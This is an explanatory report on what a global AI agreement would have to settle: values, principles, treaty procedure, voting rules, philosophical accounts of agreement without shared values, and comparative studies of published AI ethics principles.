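# International agreement on AI: the values, principles and monitoring that states would need to settle, and why it is hard

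## What a global agreement on AI would have to settle

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept common rules for the AI systems that they, and the companies and agencies under their authority, build and use. No such agreement covers the whole world. As of December 2026, there are only partial arrangements: statements of ethical principle, declarations from summits, a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations (UN), a new organisation based in Shanghai, and one treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), drew up the treaty. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, described the arrangements at an earlier stage as a mostly voluntary patchwork, and was uncertain whether states with such different values and interests could replace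 it with a single framework.

States have practical reasons to want more agreement on AI. Harm from AI crosses borders, because a model that a company releases in one country can help a fraudster or a hacker in another, whose government has no authority over the company. Competition also discourages caution, because if a government imposes costly rules alone, its firms may fall behind foreign ones. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom at the UN forum's first session, in July 2026. Access is also very unequal. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. Governments will therefore seek different agreements, since one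 worried about attacks will want limits on AI and one without data centres will want a share of it.

### Nine matters for negotiation

States would have to settle which values an agreement should serve. A *value* is anything people think is worth protecting or promoting, such as liberty, welfare or social harmony. The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the new body in Shanghai, refers to the purposes of the UN Charter and a people-centred approach, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At the UN forum, the American delegate stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty. Few governments would reject any of these values outright, but they would rank them differently.

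Negotiators draw *principles* from values. These are general rules of conduct, such as "AI systems should be transparent". The same value can lead to different principles. For example, concern for welfare can support either releasing a medical AI system quickly or running a long trial first.

The parties then have to decide which systems and uses the rules cover. The Council of Europe's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which is broad enough to include spam filters. A narrower agreement could cover only *frontier models*, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Negotiators might identify these models by a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation used in training above which the rules apply. They can also set *red lines* that would prohibit certain uses outright.

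Treaties bind states, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The parties therefore have to settle how far each state is responsible for its companies, and who has a say in interpreting the rules. Some recent bodies give companies seats. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July 2026 under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, includes both heads of state and executives of Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

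Meeting the duties in an agreement would cost money, and states with little AI industry will ask what they get in return. The usual answer is *capacity-building*, which means helping poorer countries obtain the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Tanner and colleagues note that the consultations before the UN forum drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

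States need national laws, a regulator and a budget before an agreement between them can change what ministries and companies do. Many countries lack the expertise and resources for this, especially when a treaty requires new legislation. The UN Secretary-General warned of this problem in 2000, in a passage that opens the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what the parties do, and *verification* means using that information to judge each party's compliance with the agreement. States can rely on each other's reports or allow outside inspections, which may expose commercial and military secrets.

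If a party breaks a rule, someone has to establish that it did, and someone has to respond. Responses range from raising the matter privately to publicizing the breach, withdrawing benefits or restricting trade. Enforcement depends heavily on whether the accused state can block a finding against it.

The text of any agreement will also go out of date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024 to deal with systems that generate text and images, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Five years is a short time in diplomacy, but AI changes a great deal in that time. Detailed rules are easier to check than vague ones but go out of date faster.

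### Soft law, treaties and ratification

How much of this states must settle depends on the legal form they choose. *Soft law* consists of declarations and recommendations that states endorse without taking on legal duties, while a *binding treaty* creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Samoa Ombudsman's *Human Rights definition of key terms* (2022), which draws on UN guidance, lists four features of a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: the parties intend to create legal rights and duties, they are states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law governs the text, and the text is in writing. Soft law lacks the first feature, so a summit declaration does not legally bind the governments that endorse it, even if it uses the same solemn verbs as a treaty.

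States begin a treaty by negotiating a draft. They then formally adopt the text, which establishes its form and content, according to the glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO. Next they sign it, but in most large treaties signature does not yet bind them. By signing a treaty that still requires ratification, a state shows that it is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It must also refrain from then on from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as binding, often after a vote in its parliament. States that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and each party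 must bring its own law and practice into line with it.

The process can stall at any of these points. The Council of Europe's treaty, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had 21 signatures by its second anniversary, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed only one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then enters into force after a wait of more than three months. It was therefore not in force in December 2026.

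A treaty can also be legally binding without being enforceable. Csernatoni praised the treaty as legally enforceable but complained in the same article that it has no robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement. The treaty's text supports the complaint more than the praise.

### Consensus and majority voting

Before any state can sign an agreement, negotiators need a rule for deciding when its text is settled. Under a *consensus rule*, a text passes only if no participating state objects. In the UN General Assembly, any one of the 193 member states can end a consensus by requesting a vote. Even so, the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* estimates that the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a state may dislike parts of a text but let it pass and explain its reservations. One reason the Assembly uses consensus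 is that its resolutions are recommendations, and a government that lost a vote has little reason to carry out advice it opposed.

Majority voting removes the veto. The Assembly decides most questions by simple majority and some, including peace and security, by two-thirds. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution on peace and security with 60 votes in favour, 20 against and 113 abstentions would pass. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to the Assembly's procedure, describes how the mere possibility of a vote changes the bargaining. Any delegation can hold out for concessions when the rules forbid voting, but when a vote is possible, a delegation that holds out too long may lose the vote, and the majority can then withdraw the concessions it had offered. Some powerful governments prefer consensus because in a vote they count for no more than the smallest member.

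Majority voting and consensus both have drawbacks for an AI treaty. A majority of states could adopt a strict treaty over the objections of the United States and China, but it would bind only the states that ratify it, and those two hold about nine-tenths of large-scale computing power, according to the UN panel's figures. Consensus might keep both countries in the negotiations, but the text would be limited to what both accept.

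### The instruments that exist

Six instruments and bodies come closest to a global framework. WAICO is the newest. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report of 9 November, say that it has 38 founding members, up from 29 at the signing ceremony in July, and that China was the first to ratify. The membership counts for the OECD principles and for the Recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, are ITU figures from 2025.

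| Instrument or body | Date | Membership | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | 47 governments (2025) | Soft law |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | 194 member states (2025) | Soft law |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | 20 states and the EU as signatories; one ratification (October 2026) | Binding treaty, not in force |
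| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | First report July 2026 | 40 experts from all five UN regions | None; supplies evidence, no policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026, second due May 2027 | All 193 UN member states | None; a forum for discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signing ceremony July 2026 | 38 founding members (November 2026) | Treaty that founds an organisation still being set up |

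The arrangements that reach nearly every state create no legal duties. The two treaties have far fewer members, and their memberships largely differ. China, Russia and India are not on the Council of Europe's list. WAICO had no Western participants at its launch, according to experts at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, who reported that the experts saw it more as display than as clear commitment. China's foreign ministry describes the organisation's focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The experts also said there were few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African signatories in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Georgia, which signed the Council of Europe's treaty in 2024, also signed WAICO's founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to CCTV News'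 *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

### Words, meaning and conduct

Many states can sign an agreement on AI and still settle little. They agree on *words* when they accept the same sentence, on *meaning* when they would apply it to the same cases in the same way, and on *checkable conduct* when each has promised something specific enough for an outsider with suitable access to tell whether it happened.

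UNESCO's Recommendation is an agreement on words among 194 states. It settles less about meaning. ITU observes that "fairness" and "accountability" remain open to interpretation according to context. Two governments that both endorse fairness could reach opposite verdicts on the same system for detecting welfare fraud without either breaking its commitment. Conduct can also be easy to check but trivial. For example, a duty to file a report within two years may reveal almost nothing about fairness. States do not have to agree on words, meaning and checkable conduct in that order. They could agree to declare every data centre above a certain size while disagreeing completely about what human dignity requires.

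### One principle followed down the list

UNESCO's member states have already endorsed human oversight of AI, but it is harder to agree on why humans should stay in control. If the aim is to protect personal autonomy, the person who matters is the one whose loan or asylum claim the system judges. A defence ministry may care more about preserving the chain of command, while people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control altogether want operators to be able to shut it down.

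States would then have to agree on what human oversight means. A person might have to approve every decision, or watch and intervene, or merely be able to switch the system off. The clause on oversight in the Council of Europe's treaty requires "adequate" oversight "tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but does not specify that the overseer be human.

The same treaty leaves some of the hardest cases outside its scope. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions can cover autonomous weapons and a laboratory's unreleased models, which are among the systems where a loss of control could do the most damage.

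For systems within scope, states also disagree about how the rules should apply to companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working for them, and each party declares how it will deal with other private actors. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database already differ. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

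Human control of AI also requires training and access to the system. A hospital in a poor country that depends on a foreign company's model may have no right to inspect the model and nobody trained to question its output. The country's government can reasonably argue that a duty of human control is meaningless without both, and the supplier's government may refuse to provide either.

National law widens the gap between international texts and practice. The EU and the United States have both signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for such systems by 16 months. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory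 licensing.

Human control is hard to check. Under the treaty, each party reports periodically on the measures it has taken and sets up its own independent supervisor. Suppose the supervisor finds a log in which an official approved 400 machine recommendations in a day. The log shows that a human pressed a button, but whether the official had the time, knowledge or authority to refuse is a matter of judgement. Governments that never agreed on what control means will judge it differently.

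If one party accuses another of letting a system run unsupervised, the treaty calls for them to settle the dispute through negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", and it sets no penalty. The accused party can answer that its oversight was adequate for the context, which is the standard it accepted.

Even a good definition of control would need revision. A person can approve every step when a system gives one recommendation at a time, but this is much harder when a system works alone for hours. The UN panel reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Treaties can be slow to revise, since an amendment may need wide agreement. An amendment to the Council of Europe's treaty, for example, takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

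## Whether an agreement needs shared values

Governments can endorse the same rule, such as human oversight of AI, for different reasons. Philosophers have long argued over whether a rule supported in this way can last. If it cannot, states would have to find common values before they could settle much else. But reasonable people who know the same facts still disagree about what is good, and so do religious and philosophical traditions. A global rule that expressed one set of values would impose those values on everyone who holds different ones.

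In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked how people who will go on disagreeing about morality could still choose principles for AI fairly. Gabriel rejected the alternative of finding the correct moral theory and building it into machines. Gabriel thought it very unlikely that any existing theory captures the whole truth, since the main Western ones all lead to strange conclusions in some cases or leave too much undecided. Gabriel also argued that even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would be a form of domination.

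### The same rules for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls first took up this problem for a single democracy. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) starts from the claim that free people will always follow different religions and philosophies, and that a government could unite them around one only by oppression. The rules for a society's main institutions should therefore not depend on any one of these outlooks. Rawls proposed building them from ideas already familiar in a democracy's public life, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. Citizens can then ask whether their own religion or philosophy gives them reason to accept the rules. If all the main outlooks support the rules, each for its own reasons, the society has an *overlapping consensus*.

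In Rawls's example, religious believers accept basic liberties because their understanding of faith leads to toleration, and followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill accept them as part of a general moral theory. Others accept them without such a theory, because they think political values normally outweigh whatever competes with them.

Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it benefits from doing so. His standard example was a treaty between two rival states. He distinguished a truce from a consensus by asking what would happen if one side became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could tolerate each other while neither could win, but both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so either would have ended toleration once it had the power.

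By that test, a limit on training runs between the United States and China would probably be a modus vivendi, because either country might drop it after gaining a secure lead. It could still be worth having, and truces sometimes develop into agreements on principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which in 1965 declared a right to religious freedom founded on the dignity of the person. The Catholic Church had taken four centuries to come to support toleration on principle.

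In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended the argument to international relations. He imagined representatives choosing principles without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected them to accept eight: independence, the keeping of treaties, equality, non-intervention, self-defence, human rights, restraint in war, and help for peoples whose conditions prevent decent government. Rawls did not require every party to be a democracy. His imaginary country, Kazanistan, reserves high office for Muslims but protects and consults religious minorities. He thought liberal countries should treat it as an equal. His list of human rights is therefore short. It includes subsistence, security and some liberty of conscience, but not the right to vote.

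On Rawls's account, democracies could make an AI agreement with non-democracies without asking them to become liberal. But he assumes that the parties are "peoples", which by definition honour fair terms even when they lose by doing so. He distinguished peoples from states, which may seek power over others or greater relative economic strength, and some of the governments that would negotiate over AI are more like states in this sense.

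Rawls also thought agreement on principles "worthless" unless the parties share rules for assessing evidence, since otherwise they cannot tell whether anyone has followed the principles. For example, two governments that both prohibit dangerous models have agreed on very little if only one of them trusts a laboratory's own tests.

### Agreement on cases

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who cannot agree on principles can often agree on what to do. They accept a result and a narrow reason for it without settling the deeper theory. In his Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he gave the example of laws that protect endangered species. Some supporters believe they have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that obscure species will yield medicines.

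Sunstein also described how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission set guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserves, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had data linking small changes in punishment to changes in crime. The commission gave up on a general theory and started from the average sentences judges had passed before.

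Sunstein applied the same label to agreements on general principles among people who disagree about particular cases. For example, people may all favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. American legislators have made such agreements by requiring regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials to decide what that meant. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics is also an agreement of this kind. Sunstein was more interested in agreements on outcomes, which are much closer to conduct that others can check.

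Sunstein saw several advantages in leaving theory out. The losing side loses one decision without having to renounce its convictions, and everyone can change their minds later without abandoning a doctrine. But agreement does not make a rule good. Everyone might understand a ban on work by people under twenty, and it would still be unjust and inefficient. Sunstein was also writing mainly about judges, who have to decide the case before them and whose decisions bind the losing side. States, by contrast, can leave treaty talks if they dislike the emerging outcome.

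*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) brought the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy. It proposed such agreements between researchers rather than states, to unite those who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with those who worry about much more capable future systems. It recommended them where a shared practical problem is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. For example, both groups could support more caution in publishing research that others might misuse, one because it fears crime and disinformation, the other because it fears the open development of advanced AI.

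Stix and Maas also set out the risks of such an agreement. The parties have not worked out where their agreement stops, so it may break down suddenly as the technology changes. A quick deal may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Careless drafting may produce only a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", instead of a certification scheme with named safety tests. Stix and Maas called this the worst of both worlds, because it discourages debate about principles without producing any policy. These risks are greater between states, because rival governments may each hope that a vague rule will restrain the other more, whereas the two groups of researchers both wanted to influence policy.

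### Agreement on a procedure

Gabriel first considered basing an agreement on human rights, which people already support for different reasons. Some hold life sacred, some see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and some think rights reduce suffering. He noted that scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights against violence, which have wide support, settle few questions about AI. Rights to goods such as health care would offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel concluded that talk of a global overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. People who disagree about both values and particular cases might still agree on a procedure for making decisions.

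Another procedure is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expected them to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thought they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong version of that last principle would require AI to benefit the world's poorest people before it could be called aligned with human values. Real negotiators know whom they represent, so they can use the veil to test a proposal but not to reach a decision. They could ask, for example, whether they would accept the same limit on computing power if their country had no data centres.

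People have endorsed the result of a vote, but voting can fail to produce a stable winner. Suppose three equal blocs of states vote on frontier models. The first prefers a ban, then licensing, then mere disclosure. The second prefers licensing, then disclosure, then a ban. The third prefers disclosure, but would take a ban over licensing because a ban would also stop the rich countries' firms. A ban then beats licensing by two blocs to one, licensing beats disclosure, and disclosure beats a ban. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining individual rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. Voting also requires a decision about who is represented, and Gabriel left open whether that should be states or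 individuals.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether the principles that govern a language model should reflect average opinion, expert judgment or the outcome of a democratic process, or should put basic rights or the most vulnerable people first. Choosing among these is already a moral decision. The paper also argues that any procedure has to separate legitimate differences from preventable harm, which requires some view of what harm is. With a fair procedure, the parties therefore need fewer shared values, but they still need some.

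### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

Advocates of agreement without shared foundations often point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which Stix and Maas count as an incompletely theorized agreement. While the United Nations was preparing the declaration, UNESCO asked thinkers from around the world for their views on human rights. According to Lewis, when someone asked the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different beliefs could agree on a list of rights, he replied that they could agree "provided no one asks us why".

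The remark is a poor guide to how governments reached the agreement. Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, notes that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, and Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes his role in the drafting as marginal. UNESCO tried to shape the text but failed, partly because of American opposition within the UN, according to *UNESCO and the United Nations Rights of Man Declaration*. Government delegates wrote the Declaration in a commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt.

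The delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights left some of its philosophical foundations open. The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, helped keep references to God and nature out of the first article. He also wanted it to reflect the Confucian idea of *ren*, an awareness of other people that the Chinese character expresses by joining "person" and "two". The drafters added the word "conscience", which loses most of that meaning. Even so, a Confucian can read the article as a statement about relations between people, while a liberal can read it as one about individuals.

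The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) objected to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights while it was still being drafted. Melville Herskovits, who wrote the statement in response to UNESCO's survey, argued that "the individual realizes his personality through his culture", so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. A Pomona College handout, *Anthropologists and moral relativism*, finds three arguments in the statement: individuals are free only if their group is free, Europeans had treated other peoples so badly that those peoples needed protection, and each culture should define its own members' rights. Only the third is an argument against universal rights, and the first is itself a claim about all human beings.

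On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions: the Soviet Union, five other communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Leaving out a justification for the rights could not have secured all eight votes, because some of these states objected to the rights themselves. Saudi Arabia opposed the right to change one's religion, and South Africa was introducing apartheid, which plainly conflicted with the Declaration.

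The Declaration was also soft law. Governments took until 1966 to turn it into two binding treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second, so although both governments can praise the Declaration, they have accepted different parts of it as law.

### Whose values count as universal

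The UN had only 58 members in 1948, and most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule and had no vote, so the anthropologists had reason to suspect that "universal" meant European and American. *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989) addresses a related worry, that Rawls's approach makes philosophy "political" in the wrong way. Rawls meant his principles to stand independently of existing outlooks rather than be a compromise among whichever ones happen to be strong. That independence is hard to achieve when governments with most of the world's computing power help write the rules.

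Not everyone outside the West saw universal rights as a foreign imposition, however. The Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir told UNESCO's survey that the days of closed civilisations with separate conceptions of human rights were "gone for good", according to The UNESCO Courier. The American Anthropological Association later changed its position. Its 1999 *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline and adds collective rights.

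Other traditions can also change what an agreement contains. Gabriel mentions *Ubuntu*, a set of ideas from sub-Saharan Africa which holds that "a person is a person through other persons" and that human dignity depends on respect for relationships. If an AI system refuses loans, a liberal may object that it denies applicants an explanation they could contest, while an adherent of Ubuntu may object that it replaces a relationship in which lender and borrower have duties to each other. Both could support a right to meet a human lender. But they might disagree about family data, because the liberal would ask for each person's consent and the Ubuntu adherent might think the family should decide together.

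Confucius taught in the *Analects* that an exemplary person seeks harmony without sameness. Harmony in this sense requires parties that differ and adjust to one another, so a treaty that made every country's AI law identical would not achieve it. Confucianism also gives rulers and families duties of care, which can justify more official guidance of behaviour than a liberal would accept.

In a 2020 paper that Gabbott discussed in the magazine Noema, researchers from Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the University of Cambridge argued that countries can cooperate on AI without first agreeing on values. They thought misunderstanding damaged trust between East Asia and the West more than people usually suppose. For instance, some English translations of China's 2017 AI plan changed the aim of becoming "a primary AI innovation center" to becoming *the* primary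 one, and a former head of Google then cited the plan as evidence that China meant to dominate the industry. The researchers also pointed out that Chinese regulators had banned more than 100 apps for breaching data privacy, although many Westerners assumed that China cared little about privacy.

The paper's evidence supports its claim about misunderstanding better than its claim about cooperation. The paper accepts that deep differences would remain over the relationship between individual, society and state. It also cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that did not need consensus on ethics, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

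### Interpretation and unavoidable choices

Critics argue that, without shared values, an agreement becomes too thin to guide the parties once they have to interpret it. The researchers from Cambridge and Beijing replied that a rule supported by several traditions is sturdier than a rule supported by one, because it survives if one justification loses its appeal. That is plausible for a precise rule, but if the wording is vague, each tradition may be supporting a different rule. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that abstract wording is useful because it lets people with opposed views adopt a constitution, while agreements on particular practices let them live under it. National courts supply many of those practices. Without a court or some other body to interpret it, an AI treaty would leave each government to interpret its own duties.

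Some disputes also leave no neutral option. A country's law either lets the police scan every face in a public square or does not. An international agreement can avoid the choice by letting each state decide for its own territory, and the researchers from Cambridge and Beijing thought such variation acceptable in some fields, including health care. But if a government uses face recognition to find dissidents, an agreement that leaves the matter open in practice favors the government. Gabriel denied that merely controlling a territory gives someone the right to decide how AI is used there. Rawls's short list of human rights would set a limit, but governments that put collective security first could still argue that their surveillance respects those rights.

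The case for leaving values aside is stronger where states threaten one another. Rival governments that share no view of individual rights could still agree never to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, because each has reason to fear an accidental war. They have no similar common interest in how each monitors its own citizens.

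## What published AI principles have in common

Governments, companies and campaign groups have published hundreds of lists of principles for AI, and researchers who compare the lists repeatedly find that the same few principles, such as transparency and fairness, are among the most common. This overlap suggests the beginning of a global agreement, but how strongly depends on which documents the researchers collected and how they decided that two documents share a principle.

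### Counting principles

The best-known comparison is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 84 documents by searching online collections of guidelines, Google results and reference lists until April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 1,180 tags about ethics, and two researchers grouped these into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

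These totals depend heavily on how passages are grouped. The justice and fairness category included passages about biased data, diversity, access to technology and the right to appeal, so a company that promises to test its data and a trade union that wants workers to share the gains from AI both count as supporters of justice. Jobin and colleagues themselves found that the documents disagreed about what each principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to carry it out. On responsibility, for example, some documents held developers accountable, while others named institutions or the whole industry.

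In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents and found eight common themes. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that fairness appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency in 94%, safety and security in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control and the promotion of human values in 69% each. Fjeld's team left out documents on robotics and data science, and documents in a smaller, more uniform sample tend to agree more, so the higher percentages do not show that agreement had grown since 2019.

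Corrêa and colleagues assembled 200 documents from 37 countries, almost two-thirds of them published between 2017 and 2019. Team members each read a share of the documents and recorded the words that defined each principle. One member rechecked everything, and the team merged the results into 17 groups. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, which appears to analyse the same collection, reports that 82.5% of the documents include transparency, 78% reliability and 75.5% fairness, but only 19.5% include labour rights and 6% children's rights. Governments most often named transparency, companies reliability, and campaign groups fairness.

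One of the 17 groups combines freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty. A citizen's freedom from the state and a state's independence from foreign technology therefore count as the same principle, although a government could restrict its citizens' freedom in the name of technological independence.

The studies also overlap. Both the 2019 and the 2023 samples include the guidelines of the telecoms company Telefónica and the software company Tieto, for example, so the later study is only partly an independent check on the earlier one. Most of the documents came from organisations that cannot sign treaties. In the 2019 study, only 26 of the 84 came from government agencies or intergovernmental bodies.

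### Missing countries and languages

The 2019 sample included 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none from China or any country in Africa or South America. The researchers had searched for texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Corrêa and colleagues, who could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, had a larger sample with 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China, 7 from Latin America, one from India and one from Africa. A text in Chinese, Arabic or Russian could enter these samples only in translation, and governments are more likely to translate what they want foreigners to read.

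The samples also miss rules in other formats. Corrêa and colleagues noted that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws, although only one African document met the criteria for their study. The missing countries may therefore agree with the published principles either more or less than the counts suggest. The counts show that organisations in North America, Western Europe and a few Asian countries share a vocabulary, but not what most of the world's governments think.

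Newer studies cover more countries. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen African countries and the African Union. In the broadest recent comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies from 205 countries, found 95 and coded 74 of them by their goals, methods and principles. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 and ethical use of AI in 68. The strategies differed much more over human rights as a goal, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Even EU members diverged from the EU's regional strategy on human-centred principles. A government that leaves human rights out of its AI strategy does not necessarily reject them, since it may deal with them in its laws. But widespread support for "ethical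 AI" amounts to little agreement if governments differ over what ethics requires.

Other recent comparisons still rely on European texts. EU bodies issued eight of the 13 international documents in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

Similar wording can also spread by imitation. *Decoding Global AI Governance* (Silva, 2025) found that national AI regulations align significantly with the EU's, though with dissent in Africa. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* identifies 110 Chinese academic works that refer to ethical guidelines. Of these, 43 referred to the EU's data protection law and 40 to its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, but only 21 to the Chinese government's own principles. These figures show familiarity with European ideas but not necessarily acceptance, since scholars can cite a text to criticise it.

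### What the main texts contain

The OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation have the widest government support, and they overlap heavily. The OECD has five principles, and in 2024 it added some detail, such as that it should be possible to override, repair or safely shut down a system that causes harm. It also advises governments on five areas of policy, including research and training. UNESCO has ten principles and is more specific in places. It rules out using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and its member states agreed that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to machines.

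An expert committee of the Chinese government published eight principles in June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its own. In October 2023 China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which deals mainly with relations between states. The Digital Cooperation Organization, or DCO (2025), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, has seven principles. Most of its members are in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

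| Text | Principles |
|---|---|
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Inclusive growth and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; accountability |
| UNESCO (2021) | Proportionality and avoiding harm; safety and security; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency; responsibility; public awareness; inclusive and adaptive governance |
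| China, Governance Principles (2019) | Harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusion and sharing; respect for privacy; safety and controllability; shared responsibility; open cooperation; agile governance |
| DCO (2025) | Accountability; transparency; fairness; privacy; sustainability; human-centred development; human autonomy and oversight |

Fairness, privacy and some form of responsibility appear in all four lists. Only the OECD's list includes democracy as a principle. The DCO's text refers to human rights throughout, but its seven principles do not mention democracy. China's list begins with harmony. The DCO's drafters deliberately matched their list to the older ones, starting from existing international frameworks.

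Governments differ more in how they apply such principles. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, analysed official documents from 2017 to 2024 and described the EU's approach as rights-based, the American one as market-led, and the Chinese one as state-led, through central planning and binding legislation. Du counted how often documents mention each topic, which gives a rough indication of a government's priorities but not of enforcement.

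### One word, several meanings

All the international texts appeal to *human rights*, but governments rank these rights differently. China's government describes the rights to subsistence and development as primary, while Western governments usually give more weight to civil and political rights. Suppose a government uses AI to find jobs for the rural poor and requires them to share their location and contacts. China could count this as progress on human rights, and Germany as a violation of them. One person interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2026) objected to outsiders telling other societies what human rights are.

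Documents that endorse *privacy* can differ on the role of consent and on what privacy covers. According to Corrêa and colleagues, a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepts the collection of information beyond what people have consented to, while an Indian discussion paper from the same year calls for mass education so that people can give real consent. However, the white paper came from a standards institute, and China's 2021 law on personal information requires consent or another legal ground. The DCO extends privacy to people's thoughts, choices and relationships. A company that used public posts to infer who was depressed could violate that principle without breaking a rule that only limits what data it may collect.

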